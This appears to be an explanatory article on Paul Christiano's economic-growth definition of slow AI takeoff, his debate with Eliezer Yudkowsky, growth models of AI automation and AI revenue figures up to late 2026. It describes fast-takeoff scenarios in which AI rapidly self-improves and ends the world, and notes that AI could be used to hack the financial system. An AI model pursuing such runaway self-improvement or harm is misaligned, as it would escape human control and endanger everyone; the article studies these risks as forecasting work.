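# Economic growth as a test of slow AI takeoff: the predictions and the evidence to the end of 2026

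## What slow takeoff was predicted to do to world output

AI takeoff is artificial intelligence's transition from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have argued for years about how long this transition will take, because that determines how much warning everyone else gets. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed classifying a takeoff as slow or fast by what happens to world output, the inflation-adjusted value of all final goods and services the world produces in a year.

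Christiano expected growth to speed up enormously over several years, before AI reached its full power. His best-known opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to write about AI as a threat to human survival. Yudkowsky expected output to grow at its usual pace until AI abruptly ended the world. Statistical agencies already measure output, whereas most forecasts in the field concern things that nobody knows how to count.

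### The definition and its arithmetic

Christiano published his essay *Takeoff Speeds* on his blog, The Sideways View, on 24 February 2018. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over "a complete 4 year interval" before it ever doubles within a single year. He added that, similarly, an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year doubling, and so on.

If output doubles in *n* years at a steady pace, its annual growth rate is 2^(1/*n*) − 1.

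| Time to double | Steady growth a year |
| --- | --- |
| 1 year | 100% |
| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| about 14 years | 5% |
| about 23 years | 3% |

World economic growth has recently been near the bottom of this table. At a steady rate, doubling output in four years would require growth of roughly six times 3% in each year. Uneven growth could also double output in that time, for example with three years at 11% and a fourth at 50%.

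The word "complete" means that the four-year interval has to end before the one-year doubling starts. Without this requirement, even the fastest takeoff would count as slow. For example, if output stood still for three years and then doubled in the fourth, those four years would count as a four-year doubling.

The definition specifies the order of the doublings but not their dates. A four-year doubling would count as a slow takeoff whether it began in 2028 or 2090, provided that the one-year doubling came afterwards. If output never doubles within a year, takeoff in this sense is neither slow nor fast.

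Yudkowsky was willing to argue on Christiano's terms as long as an AI that consumed the solar system in a few days counted as the first one-year doubling. On that reading, takeoff is fast if world output doubles in one year, or AI causes a catastrophe such as killing everyone, before a four-year doubling is complete.

### Why Christiano expected growth to speed up first

His reason was that before the world has incredibly powerful AI, it will have AI that is "merely very powerful". This weaker AI would be enough to make the economy grow by, say, 50% a year, but not 100%. He thought the gap between the two kinds of AI would probably last years, rather than months or decades.

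He used output as an indicator because he expected faster growth to accompany the other effects of very powerful AI, such as large military advantages. If he was right, AI would already have transformed the world by the time people made their decisions about the most dangerous systems. If the fast view was right, they would make those decisions in a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody would be about to gain enough of an advantage to dominate everyone else.

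Many readers misunderstand the word "slow" here. AI Impacts, an AI forecasting research group, compares Christiano's definition with an older one from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano's gap of several years would be moderate on Bostrom's scale. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense also affects the world more at an earlier stage of the technology than a fast one would, because AI transforms the economy before superintelligence arrives rather than at the same time.

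Yudkowsky thought this phrasing was disingenuous. He pointed out that people who believe in slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later, so they expect big economic effects later too, measured from today. He suggested picturing two curves, with the slow one starting to rise shortly before the fast one peaks, then climbing gently and peaking later. Both men can be right, because "sooner" in Christiano's sentence is relative to superintelligence and doesn't specify a decade.

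The case for slow takeoff rests on two premises. The first is that a worse version of a thing is easier to build than a better one, so somebody will build it first. The second is that a slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would have almost as large an impact. Christiano thought this kind of reasoning had a very good record with past technologies, and that nuclear weapons were the biggest exception.

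The counter-argument Christiano took most seriously was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Their brains are similar, yet chimpanzees have achieved far less. If the last AI system before truly powerful AI is like a chimpanzee compared with a human, it will be of little use, and growth won't accelerate before powerful AI arrives. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness or the ability to do science, so the jump came in abilities that nothing was optimising. AI developers do optimise for usefulness, so he expected it to rise more smoothly.

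Yudkowsky replied in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of his comments on the essay and of the online conversation that followed. He argued that, whatever evolution was selecting for, it produced humans through a small change to something like a chimpanzee, so some small changes must open up a great many abilities at once. Developers could find such a change before their weaker systems had spread through the economy.

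He objected more strongly to the second premise, arguing that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but those weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. His other example was the nuclear pile, whose behaviour depends on how many new fissions each fission causes on average. The reaction dies away if that number is 0.999 but grows without limit if it is 1.001, though the two piles are almost identical. He thought self-improving AI would behave the same way.

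Christiano answered that if some AI could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, a weaker system built years earlier could have done the same in a month, and would have taken off first. He thought a hard takeoff was very likely, however, if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day became willing.

Yudkowsky's examples show that smooth progress in a technology can produce a jump in what it does, but an analogy with uranium doesn't establish whether AI is that kind of technology. Christiano's argument has a similar weakness, because it depends on the earlier, weaker system being useful enough, and in use for long enough, to double the world economy.

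### Growth on trend until the end

Christiano's essay had described the fast view as one on which growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% a year without stopping at 30%. In his commentary of 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky said this did not match his view. He wrote that his main expectation was that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". On this view, world GDP stays on its trend line until the world ends, so there is never a year of 3,000% growth.

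The 5% was a figure from memory, and later in the conversation Christiano put the current rate at 3 to 4%. The difference doesn't affect Yudkowsky's prediction, which was that growth would not accelerate at all. He expected regulation and slow adoption to keep weaker AI from moving GDP much, even if it earned a lot of money in some parts of the economy.

An example from Yudkowsky shows most clearly how far apart the two forecasts are. If things in the AI field began to feel crazy in 2025, a four-year doubling of world output that started then could finish only if the world lasted until 2029. Yudkowsky saw no reason to assume that it would. Christiano replied that if machines were enclosing a star by 2025, he would have been wrong, because some of the assumptions behind his forecast would have failed.

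Yudkowsky also disputed whether output deserved the attention at all. He said that "caring about GDP still feels pretty alien to me", and suspected that the discussion of it obscured a more important disagreement.

### What each side agreed to watch for

Christiano wanted a prediction that could be tested before any catastrophe, so he proposed that world output would first grow by 10% in a single year. He thought this was very likely, although it might happen too late to be of much help. Yudkowsky thought 10% growth would be hard to reach, and he wanted to exclude a year that reached it only by rebounding from a pandemic. He said that if AI had clearly spread so widely that it caused 10% growth, he would accept that this looked like the start of Christiano's forecast coming true. He added that such growth was also possible under his own model.

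In a separate exchange of comments in late 2021, after Christiano had offered to bet with him on any question in AI, science or technology, Yudkowsky summed up the signs they had found so far that would distinguish their views. Huge increases in GDP would support Christiano's view, and early success by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the best secondary-school mathematicians, would support his own. He called this a pretty bare portfolio. He gave AI at least a 16% chance of a gold-medal performance by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave it less than 4%. Yudkowsky set aside the formal challenge's requirement that the winning system be open source, which he treated as a question about how companies behave.

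The two signs are compatible. Christiano said in the same exchange that an olympiad gold medal could well come long before any massive economic impact, though he would be surprised if it came within three years. An early gold medal is therefore evidence against his view of how fast AI improves, but it doesn't directly affect whether a four-year doubling comes first.

Both men noticed that growth figures could only count in Christiano's favour. A year of 10% growth caused by AI would support him, but a year of 3% growth would settle nothing, because he too expected ordinary growth until AI became very powerful. He told Yudkowsky that the bet could not resolve the other way until the end of days. When Yudkowsky asked whether his own forecast had any signs people could observe beforehand, they found little beyond possible jumps in what AI can do.

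### The odds they gave

Neither man was certain, and Christiano was less certain than his role in the argument suggests. He later said that when he wrote the essay in 2018, he put the chance of fast takeoff at about 30%, meaning a one-year doubling of world output with no four-year doubling before it. He repeated the figure in comments on the debate with Yudkowsky, and put 10 to 20% on the wilder world Yudkowsky had in mind. Scott Alexander reported the chance as about one in three in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in April 2022.

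The other 70% included outcomes besides slow takeoff. Christiano gave odds similar to his 10 to 20% to several other strange futures, including one with no explosion of growth and one in which a single dominant power halts growth before it reaches four-year doublings.

Later still, Christiano raised his chance of fast takeoff to 40 or 50% in a comment on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*. This forum post divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. If the AI part grows much faster than the rest, it stays too small to notice until AI is almost transformative, and then it dwarfs the rest. GDP could therefore jump suddenly even if the technology progressed gradually. When Christiano commented, he guessed that revenue from general-purpose AI was still in the billions of dollars. He said that nearly all of his 40 or 50% lay in worlds quite close to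 the boundary of his definition, and that his odds of truly abrupt scenarios had fallen below 10%.

His simple calculation shows what "close to the boundary" means. In it, AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 100% of human output to 300%, which takes the total from two to four times human output. Over the four years before that, AI output rises from 1/81 of human output to 1/27, 1/9, 1/3 and then 100%. If human output stays flat, total output grows by about 2%, 7%, 20% and 50% in those four years, which together fall just short of a doubling. Ordinary growth in human output is enough to complete the doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow.

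If AI output instead quadruples every year, the same calculation gives growth of about 1%, 2%, 9% and 33% in the four years before the year of the doubling, or about 50% in total. Ordinary human growth isn't enough to bring that to a full doubling, so this takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition. Even so, the economy grows by a third in the year before output doubles, which is far above trend. The definition separates two paths that would feel much alike to anyone living through them, and Yudkowsky's forecast is far from both. On either path, AI adds only a point or two to growth four years before output doubles in a single year, so the early years are also easy to miss. Christiano expected the real path to be slower than this calculation implies, partly because AI and people would be worth more together than apart.

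Yudkowsky did not give a probability in the September conversation, but he called it "a massively overdetermined point" that there would be no prior four-year doubling, meaning that he had more than enough reasons to believe it. Rob Bensinger, then his colleague, thought that Yudkowsky would put slow takeoff far below 30%, because many things would have to go right. AI good enough to double the economy would have to exist before the world ends, not lead to superintelligence within four years, and get past regulators and into wide use during that time. Another participant then guessed that Yudkowsky would give 5% to a slow takeoff, 80% to a fast one and 15% to something else.

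Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who took part in the same discussion, held a view closer to Yudkowsky's. He put the probability of fast takeoff at 70% in an intuitive sense of the term, and at about 85% if it was defined by doublings of world output. He also objected to that definition because he doubted that GDP would provide a warning in time.

### The measures

Economists can't directly measure AI's effect on world output, so the evidence comes from several narrower measures. Gross domestic product (GDP) is one country's output, and world output, also called gross world product, is the total for all countries. Both exclude goods and services that firms use up in making other products. When a bank pays for an AI service, the fee is part of the cost of banking and only the final product counts toward GDP, so a dollar of AI revenue doesn't necessarily add a dollar to output.

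AI companies often report a run rate, which is the revenue of a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year. When a company is growing quickly, its run rate is well above its actual revenue for the year. For example, a firm that took in $1 billion in June has a run rate of $12 billion, even if it took in only $5 billion over the previous twelve months.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. This spending can raise GDP during construction, before a data centre makes anyone more productive. Its contribution to growth is how many percentage points of GDP growth it accounts for. For example, if a type of spending makes up 1% of GDP and grows by 50% in a year, it contributes about half a percentage point.

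Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that neither more labour nor more capital explains. If output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and hours by 1%, and capital earns a third of all income, labour productivity rises by about 2%. Capital accounts for one percentage point of the output growth and labour for two-thirds of a point, which leaves about 1.3 points for TFP. Labour productivity can rise just because heavy investment gives each worker more equipment. A rise in TFP would mean that the economy was getting more output from the same amount of labour and capital.

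## What economic history and growth models say about the order of the doublings

### Past accelerations

World output has broken Christiano's slow pattern before, though at far lower growth rates. For each date in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), AI Impacts calculated how many years (*n*) output had taken to double, then checked whether it had already completed a doubling in 4*n* years or less. Output broke the pattern if it had not. The figures came from Wikipedia, whose main source was a 1998 dataset by the economist J. Bradford DeLong.

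Two periods failed the test. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, as agriculture began, though it had probably never before doubled within 24,000 years. Records from that time are sparse, but at the growth rate just before 10,000 BC, output would have taken about 45,000 years to double. The Industrial Revolution, the best-documented acceleration in history, passed the test and so was slow in Christiano's sense.

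The economist Robin Hanson describes economic history as three periods of roughly exponential growth, under foraging, farming and industry, each with a much shorter doubling time than the last. If AI quickly started a fourth period with a doubling time of months, output could skip the four-year doubling. The economist Michael Kremer proposed a rival account in 1993, in which the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, so an eight-year doubling is followed by doublings of four years, two years and one year.

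We can't tell from the data which account is right. Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), found very little support for Kremer's pattern, and traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in an older book. He thought a one-off change of pace around the Industrial Revolution fitted the evidence at least as well. Christiano replied that growth since 1500, where the data are better, looks like continuous acceleration and fits three exponentials terribly. He accepted that the population figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use. Both AI Impacts exceptions are even older, so they are weak evidence that output can skip a doubling.

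In the same exchange, Christiano estimated roughly how a small, fast-growing part of the economy could cause an apparent jump in total growth. If an automated sector doubles every year or two, it adds about five percentage points to annual growth once it makes up a tenth of the economy, and ten points a year or two later. He still thought this was unlikely to cause a fast takeoff by his definition, given the numbers and how much AI and people depend on each other.

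### When AI output simply adds to human output

Christiano's simple calculation, with AI as a perfect substitute for people, extends to any steady rate of AI growth. Let human output stay at 1, and let AI output be *a* and multiply by *g* each year. Total output is 1 + *a* now and 1 + *ga* a year later. It doubles over that year if 1 + *ga* = 2(1 + *a*), so the first one-year doubling starts when AI output reaches

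*a* = 1/(*g* − 2).

Four years earlier AI output was *a*/*g*⁴. Dividing total output at the start of the one-year doubling by total output four years before gives

(*g* − 1) / ((*g* − 2) + *g*⁻⁴).

If this factor is 2 or more, a four-year doubling comes first and takeoff is slow. Total growth speeds up every year in this model, so no earlier four-year interval could have a larger factor.

| AI output multiplies each year by | AI output when the one-year doubling starts (human output = 1) | Rise in total output over the previous four years | Takeoff |
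| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | 2 | 2.85 times | slow |
| 3 | 1 | 1.98 times | on the boundary |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.50 times | fast |
| 10 | 0.125 | 1.12 times | fast |

At *g* = 2.5, total output grows by about 7%, 17%, 36% and 67% in the four years before the one-year doubling, so the acceleration would be obvious. At *g* = 10, output grows by only 12% over those four years combined.

The boundary lies just below 3 if human output is flat. If human output grows by 3% a year, it was only 0.89 four years before the one-year doubling starts, which makes a four-year doubling easier to achieve. The one-year doubling also starts slightly sooner, when AI output reaches 0.97/(*g* − 2). Together, these move the boundary to about 3.2.

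Faster AI growth therefore makes it less likely that the four-year doubling comes first. When the one-year doubling starts, AI accounts for 1/(*g* − 1) of total output. That is two-thirds if AI output grows 2.5 times a year, but only a ninth if it grows tenfold. If AI is still a small part of the economy at that point, it hasn't had time to produce an earlier doubling. If AI output at most doubles each year, total output never doubles within a year and the definition doesn't apply.

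AI revenue is the best available proxy for AI output, though a poor one. The model assumes that AI grows at a constant rate and does not make human work more valuable, and Christiano expected neither to be true.

### Complementarity

Complementarity is the degree to which AI output is worth more when combined with human labour and other inputs. In his comment on *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, Christiano said that AI and people were massively complementary at the time. He expected some of this complementarity to last, and thought even a modest amount would slow takeoff significantly.

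A standard formula for partial substitutes shows why. Let total output be human output, plus AI output, plus twice the square root of the two multiplied together. When AI alone could produce 1% of what people produce, it already raises total output by 21%, because people use it in their own work. More of the gain therefore arrives while AI is small. If AI output quadruples every year, total output rises about 2.7 times in the four years before the first one-year doubling, so a path that was fast under perfect substitution becomes slow. The boundary between slow and fast paths moves from about threefold annual growth in AI output to about 5.6-fold.

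Christiano put perhaps a 30% chance on differences in "horizon length" being enough by themselves to make takeoff unambiguously slow. In this form of complementarity, AI would manage short tasks much earlier than long ones, and people would do the rest. He also saw plausible arguments that complementarity would be low, because automating a whole process has big advantages over automating part of it.

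A commenter in the same discussion thought complementarity would be low enough to ignore, but that slow takeoff would be likely if it weren't. The commenter cited Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps only until the remaining parts take up most of the time. The commenter presumably reasoned that a person in the middle of an AI process would slow it so much that firms would remove the person, and that AI-run processes would then operate alongside human ones and add to their output, as in the simple model. Neither Christiano nor the commenter offered a measurement, and today's complementarity is weak evidence of how long a firm would keep people in a process once it could do without them.

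Christiano listed other reasons why AI output might not grow at a steady rate, all of which would slow takeoff. Chips and large experiments are inputs to AI progress, and their supply can't grow as fast as the supply of AI labour. Researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. Investment can't keep rising at its recent pace once it is enormous.

On the other hand, AI labour might go mostly into AI research. If half of it did, progress could speed up noticeably once AI matched the work of millions of people, long before it matched the billions in the whole economy. In that case, Christiano thought, takeoff could well be fast by some measures of output and slow by others, depending on the value assigned to AI research relative to other mental work.

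### When AI speeds up its own development

Growth economists have a theory of why growth accelerated for so long and then stopped accelerating. Tom Davidson described it in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. More ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. This feedback loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. Since about 1900, output per person in the leading economies has grown by a steady 2% a year.

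AI that could replace workers and researchers would restore the loop, because higher output could pay for more AI even if it no longer led to more children. Davidson concluded that growth of more than 30% a year by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. He also thought stagnation was plausible, because ideas are getting harder to find and the number of researchers will grow more slowly.

Davidson's second Open Philanthropy report, on a compute-centric model of takeoff (2023), simulated the loop. He defined takeoff speed as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, weighting tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" meant that automation would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority. Automating the 20% would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year,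 since world output was about $100 trillion and about half went to labour.

The model's main quantity is effective compute, the amount of computation used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson guessed that AI able to perform every cognitive task would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to perform 20% of them. He had little evidence for this figure. GPT-3 had used about 300 times as much training computation as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might take AI from 20% of the tasks to all of them, a factor of roughly 100,000. Comparisons of brain size and ability in people and animals suggested a factor closer to 100. He considered factors as low as 10 and as high as 100 million plausible.

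The simulation calculates how quickly developers would cover this distance through higher spending, better chips and better algorithms. As AI automates more tasks, it speeds up the research on chips and algorithms and enlarges the economy that pays for them. On Davidson's best guesses, the transition took about 12 years without AI's help and about 5 years with it. He then ran the model many times with different parameters, including some that made AI research easier to automate than the wider economy. The median transition took 2.9 years. The transition took less than 0.8 years in 10% of runs and more than 12.5 years in another 10%.

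In the model, automation raises output in two ways. If AI automates half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of each, so output doubles. AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people ever did, which could raise output to as much as eight times its original level. By the same reasoning, automating 20% of tasks raises output to between 1.25 and 2 times its original level. The supply of machines and equipment limits these gains. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI in every cognitive task would raise output about sixfold if the stock of other capital stayed the same.

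These figures can be roughly converted into Christiano's terms. A sixfold rise over the median 2.9 years would average about 85% growth a year, which would leave hardly any time for a four-year doubling to finish first. Over 12.5 years, the same rise would average about 15% a year, and a four-year doubling could easily come before a one-year doubling. Davidson's range therefore includes both orders, and his median is close to the boundary between slow and fast takeoff or on the fast side of it, depending on how much output had grown before AI reached the 20% mark.

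The conversion assumes that businesses adopt AI as soon as it is worthwhile. Davidson's model left out delays between developing an AI system and deploying it, and he did not define takeoff by GDP because bottlenecks could hold GDP back even while AI's abilities grew explosively. Some of his inputs also look dated. He conservatively assumed that the efficiency of algorithms doubles every two and a half years, but later estimates commonly find that it at least triples each year. He says faster progress on algorithms would shorten takeoff.

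*GATE* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, builds a similar loop into a fuller economic model. Its three parts turn spending on chips and research into effective compute, effective compute into automated tasks, and automated tasks into output. Some of the output then pays for more AI. An imaginary planner divides output between consumption and investment to make consumption as valuable as possible over time. Because the planner can foresee the returns to automation, it may invest heavily in AI well before the extra output arrives.

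Several features of GATE make growth accelerate more gradually. Building data centres and other capital costs more when it happens quickly, and an optional setting makes investors uncertain about how much computation automation needs, which would reduce their spending. Users choose how strongly AI and human tasks complement each other, but the model applies one fixed value to the whole economy, even though real complementarity would probably shift as AI improved. Epoch AI also left out AI's contribution to research in fields other than AI, which could make the model's growth too slow, and shortages of training data, which could make its automation too fast. Because GATE leaves so much to the user, it is better for comparing assumptions than for predicting which doubling comes first.

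### Weak links

Economists who expect slower growth usually believe that a few tasks AI can't do will hold back everything else. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, works this out in the most detail. In their model a machine can fully replace a worker in any one task, but the tasks are complements. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, so every task is essential, and an unlimited supply of some tasks still leaves total output finite.

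Jones and Tonetti first applied the model to the past. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, total factor productivity growth up to 2023 would have been at least 87% lower, even with machines improving as fast as they did. Most of the benefit came from moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. The weakest part of this estimate is the rate of automation, which they measured by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate was half as high, the lower bound on how much faster machines' productivity grew than people's falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

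A simple calculation shows how tight a bottleneck can be. Suppose that tasks making up a share *s* of GDP become infinitely productive and nothing else changes. With an elasticity of substitution σ, output multiplies by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Jones and Tonetti represented the automation of all cognitive work by setting *s* to one-third, which is half of labour's share of income. With an elasticity of 0.3, their usual assumption, infinite productivity in a third of the economy raises output by less than 20%, so it would never double output, in four years or longer. But the result is very sensitive to the elasticity. Output rises by 50% with an elasticity of 0.5 and more than triples with 0.75.

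Davidson's figures are higher partly because his best guess corresponds to an elasticity of about two-thirds. He also let people move from automated tasks to the remaining ones, whereas the calculation above keeps output in those tasks fixed. The two approaches use the same basic mechanism and differ mainly in numbers that nobody has measured for advanced AI.

Jones and Tonetti also ran preliminary simulations of the future, in which AI helps produce the ideas that make further automation possible. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, a rate that doubles output in 28 years. If AI instead makes the whole economy progress as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

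In the blog response *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor puts growth in the simulation's fastest scenario at 13% a year by 2040, enough to double output in under six years. He expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. A gradual acceleration like the simulated one would favour slow takeoff, because the longer doublings would have time to happen before the shorter ones.

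Weak links don't always spread growth out, though. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of these links, so much of the gain could arrive near the end. To illustrate this with the formula above, suppose AI automates another tenth of today's economy each year until nothing is left, with unlimited productivity in each automated task. With an elasticity of 0.5, output triples in the four years before the first one-year doubling, so takeoff is slow. With an elasticity of 0.3, output grows by a factor of only 1.85, and ordinary growth of 3% a year is just enough to make this a doubling. With an elasticity of 0.2, it grows by a factor of about 1.5, so takeoff is fast.

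Mild complementarity therefore supports Christiano's prediction, because it brings the benefits forward, while AI is still a small part of the economy. Very strong complementarity can work against the prediction by delaying the benefits until no tasks are left for people to do. If some tasks always need people, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, and there may be no one-year doubling.

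Jones adds that weak links may bring AI's risks sooner while delaying its benefits. An AI that was superhuman at software engineering but poor at other work might do little for GDP, yet someone could use it to hack the financial system. Damaging one essential link is enough to cause great harm, whereas faster growth requires strengthening nearly all of them. On this argument, GDP growth is a poor guide to how dangerous AI has become.

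### Calculations of the feedback loops in 2026

Economists have since tried to establish how strong AI's feedback loops would have to be to make growth explode. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a technological loop, in which progress in one field of research helps the others, from an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, completely automating software research and automating just 5% of other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks didn't prevent this if automation advanced fast enough.

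In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether such a loop is already running. They looked for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. Better AI makes research more productive, that research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make better AI. Each step has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three elasticities is greater than 1.

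They had estimates for two of the steps. They set the return to research at 1 because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year. They measured the effect of algorithms on capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7. There is almost no direct evidence on the remaining step, which is how much one extra point on the index adds to research productivity. The product of the three steps exceeds 1 only if that point adds more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

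To see how close the world might be to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's AI models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and the later Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from early in that period found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well below the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, which would make the true return even lower. They also think the return has been rising, so it could cross the threshold later.

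The 15% depends heavily on the other inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. With the other inputs unchanged, this would lower the threshold to about 7% and reverse the conclusion. But technical workers in a survey by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4% a point, below either threshold. In a METR (2026) research note, two members of the Cunningham team call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

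A self-sustaining acceleration in AI research need not show up in GDP. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output across the economy. AI might become extremely good at work that is easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, while improving more slowly at everything else. Narrow abilities would be enough to sustain the acceleration in research. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, although progress could spill over if the narrow systems discovered, for example, a way for AI to learn from far less data. Yudkowsky also expected the final stage to begin with an acceleration inside AI companies while the rest of the economy stayed on trend.

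The loop could equally run out of inputs. AI might greatly improve some algorithms but be unable to improve others, which would then limit the whole system. Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to be useful, and AI researchers may need more computing power for their experiments. If so, AI companies would have to keep finding more money to spend.

For now the money comes from investors and from the companies' own growing revenue, neither of which requires the whole economy to grow unusually fast. Cunningham and colleagues say this smaller economic loop is already operating and could speed up AI without much effect on GDP. The loop can't grow faster than the economy forever, and they list "running out of GDP" among the reasons progress might slow. If AI reaches that limit before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful, it would have to enlarge the economy first, as Christiano predicted.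 But no four-year doubling has to come first if a few hundred billion dollars of computing power is enough to make it that powerful.

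## AI revenue compared with the slow-takeoff forecasts

World output can't confirm Christiano's prediction until growth has already sped up a great deal. In a later exchange of forum comments with the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, he proposed an indicator that would move sooner, which is how much money general-purpose AI earns before AI becomes powerful enough to double world output in a year.

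Christiano said that if takeoff is slow, these systems will be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year by then, and the automation of the whole economy will look like a continuation of the trend. He said they will be earning less if takeoff is fast, but he didn't know how much less, so he suggested a range from $10 million a year, which might be the revenue of a ten-person group, to $10 trillion, just below the slow-takeoff forecast.

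In his comment on *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, Christiano related AI revenue to his original definition of slow takeoff. If AI revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars before AI transformed the world, he thought a four-year doubling would very likely come before the transformation. If revenue reached only tens or hundreds of billions, he thought the order would depend heavily on how much people valued speculative investments in AI.

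### The forecasts and the outcome

Christiano guessed that large, general AI systems would bring in around $1 billion of revenue in 2023, or perhaps much more. He thought this revenue was on track to reach $10 billion a year in another two or three years, if not sooner. He could easily imagine the technology of the time earning $10 billion to $100 billion a year with no further progress.

The two largest specialist developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, has put its revenue run rate at $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Anthropic started later and grew faster, with revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge*.

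Those last figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before listing on the Nasdaq in November. US rules require an outside auditor to check the annual accounts in such a prospectus, but not the most recent quarters. OpenAI is still private, and many of its recent figures come from press reports citing unnamed people.

Run rates are more up to date but less reliable. Anthropic's was $9 billion at the end of 2025 (Futurum Group, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*). The company announced $14 billion in February 2026 and $47 billion in May (Augment, *Anthropic's S-1*), then disclosed about $71 billion for 30 September and $81 billion for a month later (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*). OpenAI's latest reported run rate was $50 billion at the end of November (The Standard,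 *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*). That figure comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, and Reuters could not immediately verify it.

| Date | OpenAI run rate | Anthropic run rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $2 billion (company) | revenue for the year: $0.04 billion (audited) |
| 2024 | $6 billion (company) | revenue for the year: $0.39 billion (audited) |
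| End of 2025 | over $20 billion (company) | $9 billion (analysts' report) |
| February 2026 | – | $14 billion (company) |
| May 2026 | – | $47 billion (company) |
| September 2026 | about $50 billion (unnamed source) | about $71 billion (company) |
| October 2026 | – | $81 billion (company) |
| November 2026 | $50 billion (unnamed sources) | – |

The latest figures add up to $131 billion. Anthropic's figure is from October and the other is from November, so the total is too low if Anthropic kept growing in November.

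Christiano's forecast for 2023 was therefore about half of what OpenAI alone reached by the end of that year. The two companies' combined run rate passed $10 billion during 2025, roughly when he expected, but by late 2026 it was 13 times that amount. His forecast also covered every developer of such systems, so the total for all developers exceeded it by even more. His remark about $100 billion doesn't count as a correct forecast, because the revenue came from models far better than those he was describing.

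On 29 September, Mills (2026) reported a higher figure for OpenAI in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources who put its annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. That is hard to reconcile with The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, which cites a person familiar with OpenAI's finances as saying it took in $10 billion from July to September.

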